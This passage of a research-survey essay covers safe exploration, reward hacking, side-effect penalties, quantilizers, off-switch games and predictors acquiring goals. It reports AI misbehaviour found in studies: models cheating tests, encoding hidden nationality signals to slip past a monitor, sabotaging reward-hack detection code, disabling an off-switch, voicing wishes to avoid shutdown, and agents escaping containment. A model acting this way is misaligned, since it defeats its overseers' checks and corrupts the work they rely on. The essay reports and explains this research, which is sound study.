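Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs. To explore, it lets the mentor choose the action and learns from the result. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more, measured by how far its beliefs would shift if the mentor acted for a while. Since its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. By then it can predict accurately how much reward the mentor's policy would get, so it would notice if its own policy got less. Its performance therefore approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

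In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, about a fifth of the cells held traps, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, while letting the mentor choose only about 7% of its steps.

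Mentee's guarantee covers its performance, and its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its other actions may not be safe. It could wrongly infer that a cell is harmless and walk into a trap while trying to collect reward. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dealt with this by making the agent pessimistic. It takes the most probable models of the world that together account for, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across these models. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers never thought of, though the mentor still might. The guarantee assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, and in general the calculations are intractable.

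An agent without a mentor can lose reward by being cautious. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested an agent that plans for the worst because it doesn't know whether its world is safe. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, this agent had much higher regret than ordinary agents. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes a "self-confirming trap", in which the agent keeps choosing a safe action from which it learns nothing, so it never finds out that the alternative was better. A mentor who takes the alternative gets the agent out of this trap.

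Kosoy had already proved a guarantee for an agent whose adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent delegates whenever it isn't confident that an action is safe. If it plans 16 times as far ahead, Kosoy's limit on the number of delegations only doubles, and the limit on regret per round halves. The agent can end up performing better than its adviser, but the proof covers only finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world.

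### When small risks multiply

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent receives an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, rather than the usual sum.

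An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of getting through 1,000 rounds. To have a 99% chance, it would have to be about 99.999% safe in each round. A developer who looked only at averages could miss this, because if 1,000 robots each take the risk once, about 999 survive, but a single robot that takes it 1,000 times probably won't. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a tutorial, uses "ergodic" in a related sense, for processes in which the average over many parallel runs matches the average over time in a single run.

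Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to go to zero, because an average risk that falls towards zero is also not enough. Suppose an agent that runs for T rounds takes a risk of 1/√T in each. That is 1% per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million, but the agent's chance of survival is practically nil in both cases.

They proved that this is impossible in general if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also go to zero. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section doesn't help with another.

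Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent can only guess in those, so it will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Even if each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Roughly, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn by ordinary methods if no mistake were catastrophic. Advice must also carry over between similar inputs, so that using the mentor's answer to one input for another adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between them. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy's answer differs from the mentor's, which limits the number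 of mistakes. It asks for help when an input is too far from the relevant earlier ones, which limits the risk from each mistake. As the number of rounds grows, both the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help go to zero.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions permanently change their situation. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and acts independently, so acting well after falling into a trap does not make up for falling in. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average regret and its rate of asking for help both go to zero, without resets and with infinitely many possible states.

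This can take an extremely long time. The limit on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps the agent runs and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving constants aside, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 534,000 if n is 10. When n is 10, the agent would have to run about four million times as long to halve its rate of asking. The algorithm also needs a perfect way to tell how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting the agent with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

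### Records, simulations and small steps

Instead of asking a mentor, a program can learn from records of what people have already done, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. It takes no risks while it learns, but it can badly misjudge actions that are missing from the records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why. Many programs estimate the value of an action as

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

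where r is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on the future, and the last part is the estimated value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. Suppose a hospital's records support values of 60 and 70 for two treatments. A third was never given to such patients, and the program's estimate of 90 for it is just a bad guess. The program picks the highest number. If γ is 0.9, it also values the step before at 81 plus the immediate reward, when the records support only 63 plus the reward, and the error spreads back to earlier decisions. An agent that could try the third treatment would soon find out its mistake. As *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes, a program that learns only from records gets no new data to correct it.

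Developers can make the program imitate the people in the records, but *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it then often cannot outperform them. The more usual remedy is to make the program pessimistic about actions that have little data. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the records then need to cover only the situations that a good policy would lead to, not every possible one. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this caution to the aim of using the policy immediately, with no chance to correct it through further practice. The program avoids exploration by staying close to what people have already tried, which may have harmed some of their patients.

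A simulated robot can fall down the stairs a million times and start again, so the assumption that theorists make about episodes is true in simulation. Training there avoids the risk of exploration but introduces distributional shift, because no simulator matches the world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, calls this mismatch one of the field's most pressing challenges. Engineers have often overcome it, for example by varying the simulated conditions during training so that the robot learns to cope with a range of them. This protects the robot from hazards that its engineers thought to include, but if they left out wet floors, it may learn to run down corridors and first discover the danger in a real building.

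A robot can also explore the real world in small steps. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that takes only actions known to meet a safety constraint, and uses the results to infer which similar actions are safe. The 2012 paper on safe exploration restricts an agent to policies that preserve its ability to return. Finding all such policies is computationally intractable in general, so its algorithm searches only some of them. In experiments that included exploring Martian terrain, the algorithm still explored better than classical methods. Both approaches require some prior knowledge of the danger, such as that a slope rarely turns into a cliff suddenly.

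### Language models that learn by using tools

When developers train a language model to use tools, they typically have it attempt the same task many times, score the attempts and reinforce whatever led to high scores. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it runs different commands on different attempts. This exploration is usually safe because each attempt runs in a temporary copy of a computer system, which the developers then discard, so even deleting every file doesn't affect the next attempt.

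Discarding the copy undoes only what happened inside it. If the model can reach the internet, it may send an e-mail or break into someone else's server, and the developers can't reverse that by starting again. Their safety argument therefore depends on the test environment containing the model, and some agents got past such containment in 2026.

Resets can also affect what the model learns. If developers score only whether the model finished the task, an attempt that wiped a disk gets the same zero as one that gave up without doing damage. The model doesn't learn from this score that wiping the disk would be permanent outside training. Developers can add a penalty for destructive commands, but they then have to specify which commands are destructive.

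After release, a model may still explore even if its developers no longer update it, for example by running an unfamiliar script to see what the script does. This is usually harmless on a spare machine, but it may not be on a company's live database. Unlike the agents in the theorems, which start with little or no knowledge of their surroundings, the model has read many accounts of what happens when people delete the wrong thing, so it doesn't have to find out for itself. It can also read the manual or ask its user. Whether it does so when it should depends on its training, which these theorems don't address.

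### Learning alone

Developers don't have to build the kind of agent that Cohen and colleagues proved will be destroyed or incapacitated. They can settle for a cleaning robot that does as well as a competent cleaner, rather than one that becomes optimal in every computable world. They can also give it a mentor, so that it doesn't have to learn everything by itself. In this respect the theorems support the design view, since the danger comes from what developers demand of the agent and from leaving it to learn alone. Plaut and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that if an application has no mentor that is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

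Kosoy's example is harder to explain on the design view, because the first action can ruin the agent whatever standard it is trying to meet. The agent is at risk because it has to act without knowing which action is safe. If it did nothing, it would avoid the trap but earn no reward. A mentor can help only if the mentor knows which action is safe, and nobody knows whether an untried dose of a drug is safe until someone has taken it.

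## Side effects and gamed objectives: does every stated objective leave something out?

Knowing which action led to the trap would save the agent in Kosoy's example, but knowledge alone would not save the vase, because the robot's objective leaves the vase out. Not every objective has such a gap. Chess players want only to win, so a program that wins in a strange new way has done nothing wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such games with conversation and general computer use, which are so open-ended that designers struggle to write a reward that matches what they intend. Most of the work that people want to give to autonomous systems is open-ended.

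### Optimising part of what people want

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a simple mathematical model in which a person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. The attributes all depend on the same limited resources, so at some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

Suppose an office manager gives a program control of a budget for cleaning and repairs, but scores it only on cleanliness. The program can always trade one unit of repair for one more unit of cleaning. The first extra unit of cleaning is worth 8 points to the manager, and each further unit is worth half as much as the one before. Losing the first unit of repair is 1 point worse for her, and losing each further unit is twice as bad as losing the one before.

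| Units moved from repairs to cleaning | Gain from cleaning | Loss from missing repairs | Manager's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 15.75 | 63 | −47.25 |
| 10 | 15.98 | 1,023 | −1,007.02 |

The program's own score rises with every unit it moves. The manager benefits at first, so a short trial would probably encourage her to leave the program running. After four units she is back where she started, and after that her losses grow without limit.

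Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that every incomplete objective ends this way if two conditions hold. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or arbitrarily bad. At least one attribute that the objective omits must also be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns, as in the table, are a typical reason the first condition holds. If each unit of cleaning were always worth 8 points and each unit of repair always 1, the manager would gain 7 points from every unit moved from repair to cleaning, so scoring only cleanliness would serve her well. The second condition fails if a rule stops the program from cutting repairs by more than two units, in which case she keeps her 9 points.

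The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers want advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community. They reward the system only for the first two, and community health is extremely hard to measure. The total value of all four rises for a while and then falls, and the same happens whichever two they reward.

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that has to pass through a stepping stone to reach its real goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 points but the agent can reach it only about once in 1,000 steps, for an average of about 1 point per step. To encourage progress, the designer adds 50 points for each step spent at the stepping stone. Although this bonus is only a twentieth of the main reward, the agent now scores highest by staying at the stepping stone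 and never reaching the goal.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer could optimise a proxy reward without any risk of making things worse. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another could raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

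They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot can raise its proxy score only by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms, so even if it skips the kitchen to do so, the owner's total does not fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

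Even the better proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act partly at random. Suppose that under one policy it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, for an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Under another policy it always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 on both measures. Switching to the second policy raises the proxy reward by 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.9.

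Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, every proxy reward is hackable except in trivial cases. Hackable means that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and randomising lets the agent adjust those frequencies by tiny amounts. We can picture policies as points on a map and each reward function as an evenly sloping hillside above it. If the two hillsides slope in different directions, some step goes up on one and down on the other. No such step exists if they slope in exactly the same direction, in which case the proxy ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if one hillside is flat, in which case that function gives every policy the same score.

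The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum, or only those that are slightly random, because small steps in every direction are still possible. It changes if the agent has a finite list of policies to choose from, such as the eight fixed combinations of rooms. The gaps between these policies allow a proxy that ranks some of them as equal when the true reward doesn't, but never reverses their order. Skalse and colleagues proved that a non-trivial proxy of this kind always exists. But their proof starts from the true reward function, so a designer who cannot write that function down can't use the proof to choose a proxy.

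Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a hackable proxy is very strict. A dishwashing robot that somehow solved climate change would score badly on clean dishes but very well on what people want. That possibility makes the dishwashing proxy hackable, even though it is no cause for concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better one would set a threshold of true reward, below which an outcome counts as hacking. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt in which hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

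### Harm without learning

Neither theorem makes assumptions about training data. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box that raises its score by whatever means, so their result also covers hand-written planners. The learning view therefore cannot explain these failures by the machine's lack of experience. The designer lacks the needed knowledge, since people can't list everything they value, and more data about the office won't supply it.

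The theorems fit the design view better, because they apply only to systems that optimise a stated objective. But they apply to advisers as well as autonomous systems. An adviser that ranked budgets by cleanliness would put the worst one first, and the manager would be protected only if she noticed what was missing. Autonomy matters more in the extension that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add to their model, in which a person can revise the objective at regular intervals. The manager could score the program on cleanliness for two units, see that a further unit of either service is now worth the same to her, and stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can guarantee improvement if the person always names the attributes that currently matter most, the robot wastes no resources, and it does not move too far between revisions. If the program moved ten units before the manager's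 next check, she would discover the harm too late to prevent it.

Developers often train a separate model to predict people's ratings and then use its predictions as the reward. This learned reward can be wrong because the developers had too few ratings or because the ratings left something out. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

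### Penalising changes to what the agent could do

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the losses cannot occur if the robot holds constant everything that its objective omits. This is hard to do without a list of those things. In 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two leading learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, on this problem, and neither solved the test worlds satisfactorily by itself. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers used the worlds to test remedies.

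Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other objectives. Their modified reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the stated reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still earn on auxiliary objective i after taking a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary objectives can be random.

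Suppose there are three auxiliary objectives, and a robot that does nothing could earn 10 points on each. Breaking the vase would reduce that to 4 on one of them. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.67 × 6/30, or about 0.13 points. If future reward loses 0.4% of its value per step, a two-step detour reduces a one-point reward by only 0.008, so the robot goes around the vase.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In one, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out. An ordinary learner got the best outcome in two of the worlds. The full version of the method got it in all five, using 30 random auxiliary objectives and a perfect model of how each world worked. This version penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it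 would otherwise lose. A version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch.

A simpler version without a model also disabled the switch, because it compared each action with doing nothing for a single step, and shutdown was two steps away. The penalty before scaling was 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have given 250. The method can also be too cautious. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent's ability to pursue anything else, so the penalty for finishing equals λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

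*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which disturbing one pattern of cells can set off a chain of changes. The agent had one auxiliary objective, which a network produced from random exploration. In a task with unpredictable growth, it earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of the side effects. In an easier static task, it caused about 28% of the side effects. But it caused about three quarters of them in another task, and in a more crowded one it caused 63% while earning less reward. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

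The loss of performance therefore ranges from none to complete paralysis, and designers have to find a setting that prevents harm without paralyzing the system. They also need auxiliary objectives that change when harm occurs. If none of them changes when a robot reads a private letter, the robot receives no penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising but saw important challenges remaining. Researchers are still working on the method, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies it to the oversight problem on the 2016 list.

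### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

Another approach is to weaken the optimisation itself, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists among existing responses to misspecified objectives. Jessica Taylor proposed one method, the quantilizer, in 2016. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human worker might take. The system ranks these by the stated objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. If an action has probability P in the base distribution, the system picks it with probability at most P/q, as the formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows.

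Suppose one human action in a million would be disastrous but would score higher than anything else on the stated objective. A maximiser would choose it every time, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of actions would choose it at most one time in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random choice is probably safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples, but a process that selects very hard for some feature might pick the rotten one.

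*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilisation to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent picks a state at random from those whose displayed reward exceeds a threshold, then stays in it. If five squares on a grid qualify and one of them displays a false reward, the agent has a one in five chance of ending up on that square. In the simulations, ordinary learners settled on a square with a falsely high reward, while quantilising agents collected at least some of the true reward. The designer had to choose the threshold, and the paper left open how an agent could find a good one itself.

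The protection weakens with repeated use because small risks add up. It also depends on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy one would come from. If human workers have never done a task, their past behaviour provides little guidance.

Limiting a system to actions a human might take necessarily limits its performance. A system that picks from the top 1% of human actions will typically do about as well as the best of 100 human attempts, and it cannot find a brilliant action that no human would take. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that this kind of limit will reduce performance significantly, because it weakens the agent's useful planning along with its harmful planning. The paper therefore considers the method unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance.

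### Leaving the objective uncertain

In Russell's assistance games, the machine has no fixed objective and learns a person's preferences from what she does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small version to work out when such a machine would let someone switch it off. In it, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it.

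Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 points, and switching off has a value of 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, because she will stop the action whenever it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 points over acting at once by letting her switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better when the robot is also unsure whether the action is good or bad.

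But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3 points and still beats acting. At 40% the two are equal, and above that acting is better. A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it is 95% sure the action is good and the person errs 10% of the time, acting is worth 9 points and waiting 8.5. This can be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a model where the robot learns the person's preferences from signals. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

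The uncertainty also has to be of the right kind. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical term for an assistance game.) Suppose a programmer forgets about broken vases, so that every possibility the robot considers makes an action worth between 5 and 10 points. The robot doesn't know the exact value, but it is certain that the action is good. If a person reaches for the off switch, the robot can only infer that she is making a mistake. The programmer has still left out the vases, but from the list of possible objectives instead of from a single stated objective. Carey argued for systems whose obedience depends on less of the programming being correct, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

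*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions for an assistance-game agent to shut down when it should. One that is also demanding is that the agent knows everything the person has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. In such a game, the best joint strategy can require the assistant to act without asking in some cases, even though the user is rational.

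These results are theorems about small games, so they can't be used to estimate how much performance a real assistant would lose. The simplest game also leaves out the time a person spends answering each question. In the 60% example with a person who never errs, waiting remains worthwhile as long as that time is worth less than 4 points. If a company sent one employee a thousand proposals a day, the burden of asking would soon exceed that, and she would probably make worse decisions too.

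### Rewarding steps instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind that includes Rohin Shah, propose changing which consequences the agent learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action for its own reward plus all the reward that follows later. An agent can therefore learn an early step whose only use is to make a later reward easier to get. Under their method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), training reinforces a step only for

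r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing how things turn out. A step that would pay off only through a trick the overseer doesn't understand earns nothing extra.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA on the same feedback scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

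A second experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while whether their cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, which a monitor checked, and then decide from the summary alone. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, which the monitor almost never detected. It described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then rejected the English applicants. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

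The third setting was a grid in which a camera ended the task once it detected a box entering a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the later decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that listed the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues consider such tricks easier to catch, but an overseer must be able to judge each step, and a sufficiently capable agent might do a lot of damage in a single step.

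Agents trained with MONA miss strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later called it brilliant, and training with MONA would probably never have produced it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose failures people could still find and correct. MONA changes only how training assigns credit, not the model or its data, so its success in these tests is good evidence that multi-step hacking depends on a choice developers make.

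### How cheating spreads in language models

Reward hacking now happens in deployed agents as well as in test environments, and it can have effects beyond the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One way to cheat was to make the program exit early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

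The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Further training on ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

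The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. They suggest that a model which cheats against its instructions learns to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, while a model with permission does not. Anthropic calls the technique inoculation prompting. It leaves the flawed scoring in place, so developers still get a model that has learned to pass tests instead of writing working code. Preventing the cheating also stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, but to do this developers have to find the loopholes.

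The company ran this study on its own models and deliberately taught them the tricks, which makes cheating more likely. A separate group had already found a similar spread in a model that only imitated text and received no reward for cheating. In *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with the words a grader was looking for. In tests, the model wrote that it wished to rule over people and tried to avoid being shut down.

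The original cheating in Anthropic's study fits the two theorems, since the score omitted something the developers wanted and the model learned to exploit the omission. The spread from cheating to sabotage does not follow from either theorem, because no objective rewarded sabotage. The model generalised from a narrow set of examples to conduct they did not cover, as the learning view would predict. Yet a short change to the instructions removed most of the spread without changing the reward, so developers had some control over what the model learned from the same flawed score.

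## Whether systems built only to predict acquire goals anyway

Anthropic's model learned to cheat because its training rewarded results. Developers could instead train a system only to predict, scoring it solely on accuracy. This is the design view's clearest alternative to building agents, but it works only if predictors don't develop goals that nobody gave them. They could develop such goals in at least two ways. Training might favour predictions that influence the world, or the predictor might copy goals from the people whose writing it learned from.

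### Predictions that change what happens next

A news site's recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score in two ways. It can learn what its readers like, or it can change who its readers are, for instance by showing inflammatory articles that drive moderate readers away and leave a more predictable audience. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner will use the second method. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a shift that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

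In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. Its penalty is the squared error, so its best guess for each is zero. However, if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected penalty by about 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 in the next round. A program fails the test if it makes a less accurate guess now so that the next round is easier to predict.

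Ordinary programs passed the test because they adjust their guesses to reduce the error in the current round, and a guess above 0.5 increases that error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which developers use to tune learning programs. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that has been guessing high faces an easier task, so it scores better and the loop copies it. Large populations often failed the test, even though each learner still adjusted itself only to reduce its current error.

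In a second test, an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent set to maximize only its immediate reward should therefore never cooperate, but agents trained with the outer loop often did. A standard method called Q-learning sometimes failed even without an outer loop, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its last action, so its data mostly showed the results of cooperating twice in a row or defecting twice in a row, which hid the immediate gain from defecting.

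Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers become more interested in the topics it shows them and leave if they get bored. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both its readership and its readers' interests changed faster. When they compared recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop caused extra change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit their influence on readers. They built this influence into the simulation, so the experiment can't measure how strong it is on real sites.

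Their remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its manipulation. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The score stayed the same throughout these experiments, so the design of the training process determined whether learners exploited their influence. That supports the design view, but developers could easily make this choice by accident. A company that releases several predictors and keeps the one with the best record is also running an outer loop, even if it doesn't think of this as training.

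### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can affect the outcome even if the system that made it has no goal. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that rated patients with asthma as at lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed less care, they would have put these patients in danger. The effect can also be good, as when a collision alarm makes a driver brake and prevents the crash it predicted.

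Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this subject performative prediction in 2020. A forecast is performatively consistent if it is still correct after people react to it. Suppose depositors rush to withdraw their money whenever a forecaster puts a bank's chance of failing above 50%, and the bank fails 99% of the time when they do and 5% of the time when they don't. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are both consistent, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish.

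If developers select forecasters by their squared error after publication, they favour those that cause the bank run. The run makes the outcome more certain, so the expected error is lower for the 99% forecast (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099) than for the 5% forecast (0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475). A forecaster selected this way could learn to cause bank runs even if no one rewarded it for harming a bank.

Sometimes any forecast that is published will be wrong because people react to it. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam exceeds 50%, the real chance might be 10% after such a forecast and 80% otherwise.

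### Characters learned from text

Language models first learn by predicting what people wrote, and people write in pursuit of goals. To predict what an ambitious politician would do in an unfamiliar situation, a model probably has to work out what would serve the politician's ambition. This doesn't make the model ambitious. A better imitator of a mediocre chess player still plays mediocre chess, whereas a system whose goal is to win plays better as it becomes more capable. But a model that can imitate many characters may start imitating one it shouldn't.

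Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of this in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. According to a Japanese summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it recommended violence. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found it in several other models.

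The model was trained by supervised learning, so it received no reward for results. The follow-up *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two comparisons that help explain the effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code that a user has not asked for fits at least two rules, "write flawed code" and "harm the user", just as several rules fitted the office robot's six labels. When the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, the second rule no longer fits.

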